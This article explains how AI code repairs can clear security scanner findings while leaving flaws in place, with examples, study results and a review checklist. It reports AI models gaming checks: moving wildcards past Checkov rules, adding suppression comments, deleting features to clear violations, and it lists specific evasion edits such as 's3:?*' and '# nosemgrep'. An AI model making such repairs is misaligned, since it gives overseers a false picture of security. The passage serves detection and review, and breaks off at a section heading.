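# When AI Code Repairs Satisfy a Security Scanner Without Removing the Flaw

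## What a scanner checks and what a repair has to achieve

A security scanner is a program that inspects source code or configuration files, usually without running them, and reports each place that matches one of its rules as a *finding*. Scanners are cheap and fast, so many companies run one automatically each time a developer changes the code. Some now pass the findings to a large language model (a system trained to produce text and code) and ask it for a repair. The obvious way to grade the repair is to run the scanner again and check whether the finding is gone. The *clearance rate* is the share of targeted findings that disappear after repair, for whatever reason.

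A *flaw*, unlike a finding, is the actual weakness, either something an attacker could do or a permission that should not exist. A finding without a flaw is a false alarm, and many flaws produce no finding. When someone edits code to clear a finding, the finding can disappear while the flaw remains.

### One rule, five policies

Suppose a company keeps its monthly reports in S3, Amazon's file storage service. A web application displays the reports, so it needs to read them but not change or delete them. Its access policy, a short file listing what the application may do, allows the action `s3:*` on every report. The asterisk is a wildcard, so the policy allows every S3 action, including deletion. The company's scanner has a rule that flags any policy containing the text `s3:*`. The warning is correct here, because an attacker who took over the web application could delete the reports.

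The company needs a *security property* to define what a repair must achieve. This is a testable statement of what must be impossible after the repair, written without reference to the scanner's rule. Here it could be "the web application cannot delete or overwrite a report". The application must also still work as intended. Four edits make the rule stop firing.

| Actions the policy allows | Rule fires? | Can the application read reports? | Can it delete or overwrite them? | Result |
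|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` (original) | Yes | Yes | Both | Flaw present |
| `s3:GetObject` | No | Yes | Neither | Verified fix |
| `s3:?*` | No | Yes | Both | Surface fix |
| `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` | No | Yes | Overwrite only | Partial fix |
| None (statement deleted) | No | No | Neither | Broken repair |

`s3:GetObject` permits reading and nothing else. That edit is a *verified fix*: the security property holds and the required function still works. (The table assumes that no other statement grants the application anything. In a real account one has to work out the *effective permissions*, the full set of requests that a policy allows once all its statements are evaluated together.)

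In Amazon's policy language a question mark stands for any single character, so `s3:?*` matches any action name with at least one character and therefore allows every S3 action. This is a *surface fix*, which clears the finding and leaves the code working but doesn't remove the flaw. The policy that adds `s3:PutObject` to `s3:GetObject` is a *partial fix*, which reduces what an attacker can do but doesn't satisfy the security property, because `s3:PutObject` lets the application write files, including over existing ones. Deleting the statement is a *broken repair*, which clears the finding by removing or breaking something the task requires.

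The same rule can also produce false positives. A policy may contain a statement that *denies* `s3:*` to some user, and the text match flags that too. A model that removed the flagged text would make the company less safe.

A repair that breaks a program can pass attack tests as well as the scanner. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from BaxBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application and the evaluators then attack the running server. The specification requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, meaning on every network interface, so that the tests can reach it from outside its container. The scanner Semgrep has a rule against that setting. A model that follows the rule typically binds the server to a loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine.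 The functional tests and the attacks then both fail because they can't reach the server, and anyone who counted only failed attacks would record an improvement. *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in Kubernetes, a system for running applications in containers, where scanners may flag network access that a monitoring application needs.

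Human programmers write partial fixes too. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could be written outside the destination folder. In 2016 the project added a check that rejected any entry whose full path did not start with the destination folder's path. The check only compared characters, so if the destination was `/tmp/x/target`, it accepted `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, and an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder whose name began with "target". The project closed that gap more than nine years later by requiring a path separator after the folder's name. Throughout that time, replaying the originally reported attack would have suggested that the repair had worked.

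An *oracle* is any procedure that decides whether a repair is correct. A scanner, a test, an exploit (a working attack) or a human judge can serve as one. The scanner gives the same result for all four edited policies in the table, but trying to read, overwrite and delete a report with the application's own credentials would distinguish them. Iranmanesh and colleagues warn of what they call the oracle-reuse problem, in which the same alert, crash or test is used first to guide the repair and then to certify it. The remedy is an *independent oracle*, one that the repair system has not seen or been optimised against.

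### What different scanners can detect

The `s3:*` rule searches text, the simplest check a scanner can make. It matches the string in comments as well as instructions, whether the instruction allows or prohibits access, and misses the same permission written any other way.

Other scanners first parse the code into a syntax tree, the structure a compiler uses to record function calls, their arguments and how statements nest. Bandit, a scanner for Python, builds such a tree and runs its checks over it. Semgrep's rules also follow the syntax of the source language. A rule of this type can skip comments and react only to wildcards inside a statement that grants access, but it usually cannot determine where a value came from. For example, a rule against passing commands to the operating system's shell can find the call in the tree, but the call alone does not show whether the command is a fixed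 string or includes text that a stranger typed into a web form. The rule may therefore flag harmless code, and if it only looks for strings joined inside the call, it will miss a program that joins them three functions earlier.

Data-flow scanners address that weakness by following values through the program. CodeQL stores the code in a database and tracks data across functions, so it can report when input from an untrusted *source* reaches a dangerous operation, the *sink*. Its accuracy depends on its lists of sources and sinks. Lunghi and colleagues cite work on FlowDroid, a mature tool of this type, in which fixed lists caused both false alarms and missed flaws because they were not tailored to the application's purpose.

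Some weaknesses are hard to detect with rules. A missing authorisation check leaves no suspicious line to match, errors in business logic look like ordinary code, and some vulnerabilities depend on what happens at run time. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that a static finding alone neither proves that an attacker can reach the weak spot nor defines the harm one would observe. Rules also differ between scanners. According to Pasquale and colleagues, the configuration scanners Checkov, Datree and KICS apply different rules and policies. A finding is therefore cleared only with respect to one tool and its rule set.

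Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, rejected conventional scanners as a training signal partly because tools such as CodeQL are slow and many scanners need code that compiles. Lunghi and colleagues, by contrast, could run Semgrep after every line a model wrote. The scanners that are easiest to use in an automated loop thus tend to analyse code least deeply.

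Wu and colleagues trained a language model to detect flaws. Averaged over four benchmarks, it caught about 81% of the vulnerable samples, and about 59% of its alarms were correct. It beat the alternatives they tested on a combined score, but it is still far from reliable enough to establish whether code is secure.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem well before language models arrived. In the early 2010s, several prominent systems used a method called "generate and validate". Given a program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed, they produced many altered versions of the program and kept those that passed. The developers of GenProg, the best known of these systems, reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects.

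In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches. Only 110 of 414 GenProg patches gave the right output on the test inputs that GenProg had used to accept them. The cause was what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, acceptance checks that test for something less than correct output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error". For the programming language PHP, the harness ran the test script with the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a pass.

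Even the 110 GenProg patches that did pass were nearly all wrong. Only five were correct, and those covered 2 of the 105 defects. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, correctly fixed 2 of 24 and 3 of 105 defects. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a line or block, or to leaving a function or the program early. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 defects and passing patches for 27, results at least as good as those of the other three systems.

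One of the libtiff defects was a faulty check for integer overflow. The test suite had a case in which the check fired wrongly, but none in which it should have fired. The patches passed the tests by removing the check, but this reopened a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

After Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts and added cases that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. With two more tests, it produced none. Although it doesn't change the finding that the patches were bad, the original success figure is also hard to interpret because 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" turned out to be deliberate changes in what the software did.

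The field drew a distinction from this episode that also applies directly to scanners. A *plausible* patch passes all the checks that the repair system had to satisfy, while a *correct* patch does what the developers intended. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) applies the distinction to cases where "tests, assertions or vulnerabilities found" are the only description of intended behaviour. In those cases, a patch that clears the reported vulnerabilities is still only plausible. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts how much of the later research went into stronger validation, including tools that generate extra test inputs and, more recently, models that predict whether a patch is correct.

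A scanner is usually a weaker check on a repair than a test suite. A test runs the code and compares its behaviour with an expected result, so a repair that deletes a feature fails any test that uses it. Deleting code almost never triggers a scanner finding, except under rules that look for a missing setting. Even code that does not parse can get a clean report, so Lunghi and colleagues had to discard unparsable candidates in one of the repair methods they tested. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026), a study of repairs to cloud configurations written in Terraform, ranks the disappearance of the targeted finding as the weakest of its five automated checks.

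Tests are not always stronger evidence than a scanner. A test suite that covers only ordinary use provides no evidence about attacks, and a good data-flow scanner may examine paths that no test exercises. The libtiff scripts that checked only exit codes were hardly stronger than a scanner. Using a scanner and a functional test suite together is better than using either alone, but `s3:?*` would pass both, because the application still works and the text no longer matches the scanner's pattern.

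### Goodhart's law

This general pattern is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Rewriting `s3:*` as `s3:?*` is an example of the weak form, and removing a prohibition because it contains the text `s3:*` is an example of the strong form.

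Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal *G*(*s*) for each possible state *s* of the world but can observe only a proxy *M*(*s*). The regulator accepts every state in which *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. For a scanner, *s* is a version of the code, *M*(*s*) is 1 if the rule does not flag the code and 0 if it does, and *c* is 1. All four edited policies in the table score 1.

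*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest mechanism and the only unavoidable one. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for error that inflates it. Suppose that out of 100 attempted repairs (the numbers are invented), 60 remove the flaw, 30 leave it and still trigger the rule, and 10 leave it in a form the rule misses. The clearance rate is 70%. If the model retries until nothing triggers the rule, and the retries turn out like the first attempts, the clearance rate rises to 100%, but about 14 of every 100 repairs still contain the flaw.

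The assumption about retries is generous, because the model can see from the finding what the rule matched. This is where *causal* Goodhart applies, specifically the type Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else as it was. Their example is a teacher who changes grades, which doesn't improve learning. In policies that nobody has edited with the rule in mind, `s3:*` is decent evidence of excessive permission, since people normally write it that way. After an edit aimed at the string itself, the string's absence is much weaker evidence that the permission is gone.

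Metric manipulation is the main risk for a model that sees only the file and the text of the finding. Alsaid and colleagues gave their models only these and a request for a minimal patch, so the models had to infer the security property from the wording of the finding. Keeping only the repairs that pass the scanner adds regressional error.

A model trained on the scanner's verdict is also exposed to the other two mechanisms. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Rule authors write with ordinary code in mind, but training can push a model towards code that no developer would write. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The relevant version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred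 them. Manheim and Garrabrant express the agent's new goal as the sum of its old goal and the regulator's metric. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, adds that kind of term. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds one that lowers the reward when Bandit reports findings.

Wu and colleagues recognised that their set-up could reward deletion, noting that "empty code would always be 'safe'". They award 2 points when their detector finds no flaw, and 1 more when the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the model's original answer. They subtract 2 points when the length changes by more than half in either direction, and they add a score for similarity between the old and new syntax trees. The length and similarity terms should discourage broken repairs, but they offer little protection against surface fixes, because an edit of one or two characters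 barely changes the length or the tree. If the detector finds no flaw after such an edit, the repair receives nearly the full reward.

In practice, the two kinds of model are hard to separate. Users of a commercial model rarely know whether its developer trained it on scanner output, and a loop that reruns the scanner until it reports no problems creates some of the same pressure to satisfy the scanner, even without training.

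None of these mechanisms requires an intention to deceive. GenProg searched through program changes and counted passed tests, yet it still produced patches that stripped out functionality while appearing to fix the software. Alsaid and colleagues call a surface fix a "deceptive fix", but they define it by the edit and not the motive, as one that removes the finding by exploiting a gap between what the check tests and what the security policy requires. Manheim and Garrabrant have a separate category for an agent that acts knowing how the regulator will later select, which would include a model that recognised a scanner and deliberately hid a flaw from it. That would be a more serious problem, but a surface fix alone is not evidence of it, since a careless edit and a calculated one can produce exactly the same file.

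## How to recognise a repair that only changes the surface

Developers usually see an AI repair as a *diff*, a list of the lines a change removes and adds. It arrives in a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the project. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. The patches often repeated a small set of weaknesses, including path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder). Reviewers merged many patches with these weaknesses while rejecting other changes over minor issues.

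A change can look like a security improvement and have nothing to do with the flaw. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a cloud server template that left the server's disks unencrypted. When prompted to fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched off the server's public internet address but left the disks unencrypted. The mistake was caught because the scanner, Checkov, still reported the original finding. A surface fix removes the finding but not the flaw, so the reviewer has to notice the problem in the diff.

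The table lists seven edits to look for. Each row assumes a scanner rule that flags the original and accepts the edited version.

| Edit | Before | After | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewrite | `subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)` | `subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", cmd])` | What did the old code allow that the new code refuses? |
| Narrow block beside a broad one | Allow `s3:*` on `*` | Allow `s3:GetObject` on one folder; allow `s3:*` on `*` | What do all the statements allow together? |
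| Exchanged privilege | `privileged: true` | `capabilities: add: ["SYS_ADMIN"]` | What can someone do with the replacement? |
| Suppression | `return eval(data)` | `return eval(data)  # nosemgrep` | Does anything change besides comments and scanner settings? |
| Relocation | `become: true` in the main file | The same task in an included file | Where did the removed lines go? |
| Trivial limit | Allow traffic from `0.0.0.0/0` | Allow traffic from `0.0.0.0/1` | Whom does the new limit keep out? |
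| Warning instead of a control | `delete_user(id)` | `log.warning("Admins only")`, then `delete_user(id)` | What happens if the caller ignores the warning? |

### Edits that leave the same power in place

In Python, `shell=True` passes a command to the operating system's shell. A repair that only changes the surface can replace this with a line that starts the shell by name and gives it the same command. A scanner rule that checks for `shell=True` then stops matching, but hostile input still reaches the shell.

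Alsaid and colleagues describe AI repairs that rewrote cloud access policies without changing the access they granted. One policy allowed every action on every resource. They report that the model moved the wildcard to a nested position where Checkov's rule no longer flagged it, and that the policy still granted as much as before.

A repair can also add a narrow statement beside a broad one. In one observed case, the original policy allowed all S3 actions on all resources. The model split it into a statement that named specific resources for some actions and a second statement that kept the wildcard. Amazon's system allows a request if any statement allows it and none denies it, so the narrow statement restricted nothing. Reviewers can easily miss this because the added lines look like the right fix and the line with the wildcard may not appear in the diff. In a long policy, working out the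 effective permissions may require a tool.

A repair could exchange one privilege for another, though Alsaid and colleagues describe this only as a hypothetical case in Kubernetes. The setting `privileged: true` gives a container nearly all the powers of an administrator on the machine that runs it. Linux divides those powers into separate *capabilities*, which a configuration can grant one at a time. SYS_ADMIN is among the broadest and covers, for example, mounting file systems. A repair could remove `privileged: true`, add SYS_ADMIN and pass a rule that checks only for `privileged: true`.

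Replacing privileged mode with the SYS_ADMIN capability does remove some access, because a privileged container also gets the other capabilities and direct access to the machine's devices. Whether that matters depends on the security property. If the property is "a program in this container cannot take control of the machine", SYS_ADMIN can be enough to violate it.

Rescanning with every rule helps here. *LLMSecConfig* (2025) presents a system that repairs Kubernetes files until Checkov reports no remaining issues or the attempts run out. Checkov has a separate rule against SYS_ADMIN, so the system should reject this exchange, but it would accept an exchange for a privilege that no rule covers.

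### Edits that hide the code from the scanner

Most scanners let a developer switch off a finding with a comment on the flagged line, such as `# nosemgrep` in Semgrep. The Python function `eval` runs text as program code, so `eval(data)` is dangerous if the data comes from outside the program, and it remains dangerous with the comment added.

Suppression comments have legitimate uses. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a real Python project, where a comment on a class turns off a warning about a redefined name. They note that developers suppress warnings that are false alarms or that they consider too unimportant to address. In both cases, the developer has decided to accept the code as it is. When an AI agent adds the comment, nobody may have made that decision. The scan report may not show the suppression either. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026)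 reports that some tools built around scanners honour these comments without listing what they suppressed, although Semgrep has an option to ignore the comments.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often AI agents add suppression comments to clear security findings. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter*, the manual page for a tool that detects unexplained suppressions, describes them as a common habit of AI assistants. The page gives no measurements, and its publisher has an interest in the claim.

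The closest available count is of a different way to silence a checker, the `any` keyword in TypeScript. TypeScript is a form of JavaScript that checks what type of data each variable holds, and `any` switches off that check for one variable. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by AI agents with 269 by humans. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for humans. The agents may have written more code per pull request, and programmers also use `any` for convenience when no error has appeared. The agents also differed from one another, and GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added. The result makes it plausible that agents habitually silence checkers, but it doesn't measure how often they suppress security findings.

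In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) tested a repair system that suppresses some warnings by design. They ran it on 1,000 warnings that the scanner SonarQube had raised in 106 Java projects. The system uses a language model to decide whether a warning is a false alarm. If so, it suppresses the warning, and otherwise it tries to repair the code. It then checks that the project builds, that the warning is gone, that no new warnings have appeared, and that the tests pass.

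An ordinary suppression comment will pass all three of those checks whether or not the code is dangerous, so safety depends on the initial decision about whether the warning is a false alarm. CodeCureAgent classified 30.4% of the warnings as false alarms. Joos and colleagues inspected 291 classifications by hand, covering both true and false alarms, and agreed with 91.8%. That is a respectable result for general code quality, but about one decision in twelve was wrong, so a person should probably approve each suppression of a serious security rule.

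Moving code can have the same effect as suppressing a finding. Ansible configures servers from files of tasks, and `become: true` runs a task with another user's rights, by default the administrator's. Alsaid and colleagues describe another hypothetical repair, which clears the finding by moving such a task into an included file. They did observe a smaller relocation within Terraform code, where the model copied a variable's default value, a placeholder credential, into a conditional assignment and left the original variable in place.

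An agent with access to the scanner's settings can leave the code where it is and add its folder to the list of paths that the scanner skips. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, guarded against one form of this by making the project's rule files read-only for the agents. Any team that uses a repair agent can do the same with its scanner settings.

### Code that disappears

If removed lines don't reappear anywhere, the repair may have cleared the finding by deleting the feature. Wynter's experiment suggests that such broken repairs are common. Wynter planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Three Claude models of different sizes each worked on every pull request five times, with instructions to review the change and fix any problems.

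| Model, working without an external checker | Runs in which all violations were gone | Of those, runs in which the agent removed the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 48 of 125 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 90 of 125 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 100 of 125 | 44 |

"Removed the feature" means that the agent deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or undid a renaming that was the purpose of the change. The larger models cleared more violations, but they also cleared a larger share of them by removal (27%, 34% and 44%). Counting every cleared violation as a success would give Fable a success rate of 80%, but its rate was 45% excluding removals.

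The planted violations broke rules such as which part of a program may call which, so the rates may not carry over to security findings. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests. Wynter's company sells the checker that the study evaluates, although the figures above come from runs without it. Deletion is the easiest of these edits to spot, because the reviewer can see it in the list of changed files before reading any code.

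### Weak limits and warnings

In network rules, `0.0.0.0/0` means every address in IPv4, the older but still widespread internet addressing system. Changing the final 0 to 1 halves the range to about two billion addresses. A scanner rule that looks for the exact text `0.0.0.0/0` no longer matches, but an attacker needs only one address in the permitted half. A repair could make this kind of trivial change to a numerical limit.

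AI models have used weak filters as repairs. *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which GPT improved insecure programs after a prompt about security problems, but the "fixed" versions often relied on naive measures, such as checking that input contained only letters and digits. Newer models seem to do better. In September 2025, Belozerov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 56 confirmed vulnerabilities in code from real conversations between developers and GPT. Each model repaired between 42 and 44 of them, as judged by manual review and a new scan.

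A filter that blocks only the example in the bug report is at best a partial fix, so a reviewer should change the original attack slightly and see whether the filter still blocks it. The 2016 plexus-utils check would have failed this test.

A repair that adds a warning instead of a control changes even less. Writing "Admins only" to a log doesn't stop anyone else from deleting a user. Such a repair is also possible in program code, but most conventional scanners would reject it because they check for a permission test, not a message. It is more likely to pass when a language model judges the repair, or when the repair is to the written instructions that some AI agents follow, where both controls and warnings can be English sentences.

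### The Debian OpenSSL change

The best-known human precedent began with warnings from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a running program relies on memory that nothing has filled yet. Developers received many of these warnings when they ran programs that use OpenSSL, a widely used library, to generate cryptographic keys. The warnings traced back to OpenSSL's random number generator. OpenSSL is one of the packages that the maintainers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adapt before distributing.

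The source of the warnings was one line of code that occurred in two functions:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The line mixes the contents of a block of memory, `buf`, into the generator's internal state. In the function that returns random numbers, `buf` was where the caller wanted the result written. It often contained leftover data, and mixing that in added at most a little randomness. OpenSSL's developers already had a build option that left the line out, because another memory checker had flagged it.

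In the other function, `buf` contained the seed, the unpredictable data that makes one key different from another. Valgrind could report an error there too, because some callers passed a block they had only partly filled. But without this line, the seed never reached the generator.

In May 2006 a Debian maintainer proposed commenting out both lines in a message to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list. He said he didn't know what effect this would have on the generator. An OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging. Debian released the change in its development version that September, and it later reached the stable version and other systems based on Debian, including Ubuntu.

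After the change, the main thing that still varied between keys was the process ID, a number that the operating system assigns to each running program. On Linux this number normally went no higher than 32,768, so there were only about that many possible keys for a given type of processor, kind of key and key length. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one. The affected keys included those that people used to log in to servers and those that websites used to prove their identity.

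Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the problem (CVE-2008-0166), and Debian announced it in May 2008. Installing the corrected library wasn't enough, because every key generated on an affected system remained guessable. Administrators had to find and replace all of those keys, including any copied to computers that never ran Debian.

The original code did not have the flaw, so this was not strictly a surface fix. The maintainer created a serious weakness by silencing a warning about harmless behaviour. Ordinary tests couldn't reveal it because each key was valid and encrypted data correctly, but a test of the security property, such as a check for duplicate keys, could have. A little over 200 keys drawn from 32,768 equally likely possibilities have an even chance of including a duplicate, whereas properly generated keys should practically never repeat.

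The reviewers of the Debian change could not have told from the diff alone what each deleted line contributed to the program, because the two lines were identical. They would have had to look up what `buf` contained in each function.

### Partial fixes and false alarms

Some edits are hard to classify even when the reviewer fully understands them. One policy Alsaid and colleagues examined allowed `iam:*` on all resources. IAM is the Amazon service that manages an account's users, roles and permissions, so the policy let its holder create administrators. The model reduced the action to `iam:Get*` but kept the wildcard for resources. Alsaid and colleagues count this as a deceptive fix because the rule was meant to prohibit that wildcard.

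The edit is better described as a partial fix. The holder can no longer create users or change permissions, which is a large improvement. But one of the remaining actions returns details of every user, group, role and policy in the account, which an attacker could use to plan the next step. The edit satisfies the security property "this application cannot change anyone's permissions", as far as this statement is concerned, but not "this application can read only its own role". A reviewer who writes the property down only after seeing the repair will be tempted to choose the version that the repair satisfies.

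False alarms are common, and they raise a different difficulty because there is no flaw to remove. The scanners that Belozerov and colleagues used flagged 114 files, but manual review confirmed vulnerabilities in only 48. Suppose a scanner flags the database query `"SELECT * FROM " + TABLE` because joining strings this way can let an attacker insert commands. If `TABLE` is a fixed name in the program, the query is safe. An AI system might rewrite it as `f"SELECT * FROM {TABLE}"`, which produces the same text but no longer triggers the warning.

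An evaluation should record this edit separately, because it is neither a surface fix nor a verified fix. It can still do harm. If another developer later lets users choose the table, the query becomes dangerous and the scanner won't flag it. It is better to leave the code alone and record the false alarm with a reason, preferably in the scanner's own records. A suppression comment that gives the reason is second best, but later readers can search for it.

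Acting on a false alarm can also break working code. Joos and colleagues describe a Java class with a private field that SonarQube reported as unused. The rule's documentation recommends removing such fields, but the class used Lombok, a library that generates code, and the generated code needed the field. A later version of SonarQube handled this exception.

Models may be inclined to edit code whether or not it has a defect. Wynter included five pull requests without any planted defect, and agents working without the checker usually changed the code anyway. Their instructions were to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, which may have encouraged these edits.

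The last hard case is a real safeguard that the scanner doesn't recognise. A program might clean its input with the company's own function while the rule accepts only a standard one. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) measured a similar problem in newly generated code. The study checked code from three Claude models against SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, and compared a text-matching scorer with one that graded the code by its meaning. In 21 of the 27 cases where the two disagreed, the text matcher scored sound code too low. It failed when the decisive value was not written out literally.

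The same weakness also caused the text matcher to wrongly pass a configuration that discarded a database's data when the database was removed outside production, because a conditional expression computed the setting. A remaining finding doesn't necessarily mean the repair failed. If the safeguard works when tested, the scanner's rule needs changing. Sending the finding back to the model could lead it to replace a sound safeguard with a weaker one that the rule accepts.

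### A checklist for reading the diff

Reviewers should also check whether a repair adds access. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that when agents extended an existing configuration, 24.1% of the changes broadened permissions. Changes classed as fixes stayed below the study's risk thresholds, although it calls that result tentative. The steps below start with two decisions that the reviewer should make before seeing the repair, followed by the checks, with those that take the least effort first.

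1. Write down the security property and the functions that must keep working.
2. Decide whether the finding points to a real flaw. If it is a false alarm, accept a recorded explanation and be suspicious of any change to the code.
3. Read the list of changed files. Look for deleted, emptied or moved files and for changes to tests or scanner settings.
4. Disregard every changed comment, warning and log message. If nothing else has changed, the flaw is still there.
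5. For each removed line, find out what it did for the program. For each added line, find out what it newly permits.
6. Read the unchanged code that affects the same resource or data, and check whether it still allows what the repair was supposed to prevent.
7. Name one harmful request that succeeded before and should now fail, and one ordinary request that should still succeed. Try both, then vary the harmful one slightly and try again.

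## What the Terraform study found, and how far to trust it

Terraform sets up cloud services from text files, which are grouped into *modules*. A developer describes the servers, networks and permissions that a project needs, and Terraform works out what it would have to create, change or delete in the cloud account to match. It can list these changes in a *plan* before making any of them, so an evaluator can examine what a repair would do without touching a live account.

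TerraProbe, a June 2026 study by Alsaid and colleagues, used Terraform plans to look for surface fixes. It reports that 71.4% of the real-world repairs judged for its main model were "deceptive". That figure is not reliable, because nine of the ten cases behind it involve a rule that the paper appears to misidentify, and the sample is also too small and uneven.

### Five checks and a human judgement

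The study used 28 modules in which the researchers had each planted one security defect, and another 68 from TerraDS, an archive of Terraform configurations from public GitHub projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the main model used for the repairs, alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models.

The prompt contained the file, the Checkov rule's number and name, the lines the rule had flagged, and an instruction to leave unrelated resources alone. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback. The models replied that they could not repair ten further real-world findings, which left 96 repairs per model.

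| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The targeted finding is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| 2. Checkov reports no findings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 3. The file follows Terraform's schema | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| 4. Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| 5. The plan can be compared with the one from before the repair | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

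Terraform ran with made-up credentials and never applied a plan. The checks ran in parallel, so a repair could fail the second and still pass the third. The fifth check records only that a comparison was possible and has no pass mark. Human judges then decided whether the flaw was gone.

Thirty-seven of Gemini's repairs reached that stage. The judges accepted all 23 repairs of planted defects as real fixes. Of the 14 repairs to real projects, they called ten deceptive and three real fixes. The remaining repair left the original finding in place.

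Two of the low percentages in the table understate how well the models did, because the second check counts every finding in the repaired file, including those that were there before. Since the prompt told the models to leave everything else alone, a perfect repair to a file with two findings would fail. Chauhan used a fairer version that counts only rules that failed after the repair but not before. With newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick), between 32% and 50% of single attempts produced a valid file, cleared the finding and introduced no new ones. Chauhan calls these "verified" fixes, but he relied on Checkov for all three conditions, so a surface fix could qualify.

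The fourth check depends heavily on the test environment. Many real-world modules need outside components that Terraform could not obtain in the researchers' isolated set-up, so planning failed regardless of what the model had written. When the researchers added scaffolding to supply what was missing, the number of real-world modules with comparable plans rose from 14 to 45 of 68. The drop from 83.3% to 39.6% is therefore a poor measure of how many repairs were broken.

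### Definitions and taxonomy

Alsaid and colleagues define the *security intent* of a finding as the policy behind the rule, expressed in effective permissions and independent of the syntax that the rule inspects. They then sort repairs as follows:

- An *invalid repair* leaves the targeted finding in place.
- A *deceptive fix* clears the finding, follows the schema and produces a plan, but does not satisfy the security intent.
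- An *intended fix* passes the same checks and does satisfy the intent.

Stating the intent separately from the rule is the right approach, and it is close to writing down a security property. But the definitions have no category for a partial fix, so the repair that cut `iam:*` to `iam:Get*`, one of the nine disputed cases, received the same label as a repair that changed nothing. Alsaid and colleagues also say that every deceptive fix left permissions "unchanged or worse", although their table of cases lists the access remaining after this repair as read-only.

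The taxonomy classifies deceptive fixes along four dimensions. The numbers are for Gemini's ten cases.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Syntactic bypass (9), scope manipulation (1), semantic restructuring (0), rule evasion (0) |
| Intent alignment | Partially aligned (most cases), unintentional (the output alone can't show it), deliberately evasive (0) |
| Security impact | High (9), medium (1), low (0) |
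| Difficulty of detection | Hard (9), medium (1), easy (0) |

A syntactic bypass removes the text or structure that the rule matches but leaves the dangerous condition in place. Scope manipulation tightens the code that the rule flags but leaves a broader permission next to it. Rule evasion uses an exception built into the rule. Semantic restructuring changes a policy's form but keeps its meaning, and is hard to tell apart from a syntactic bypass.

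Three of the taxonomy's four dimensions divide the ten cases the same way, nine to one, because nine of the cases involve the same rule. Alsaid and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions reflect this rule and say researchers would have to re-estimate them on a broader set. The taxonomy is usable as a list of things to look for, but ten cases can't show whether its categories are distinct.

Three people, including the lead author, tested the taxonomy on 30 cases. Their average agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This good score suggests they applied the written instructions consistently, but it doesn't show that the instructions described the right rule.

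### The rule behind nine of the ten cases

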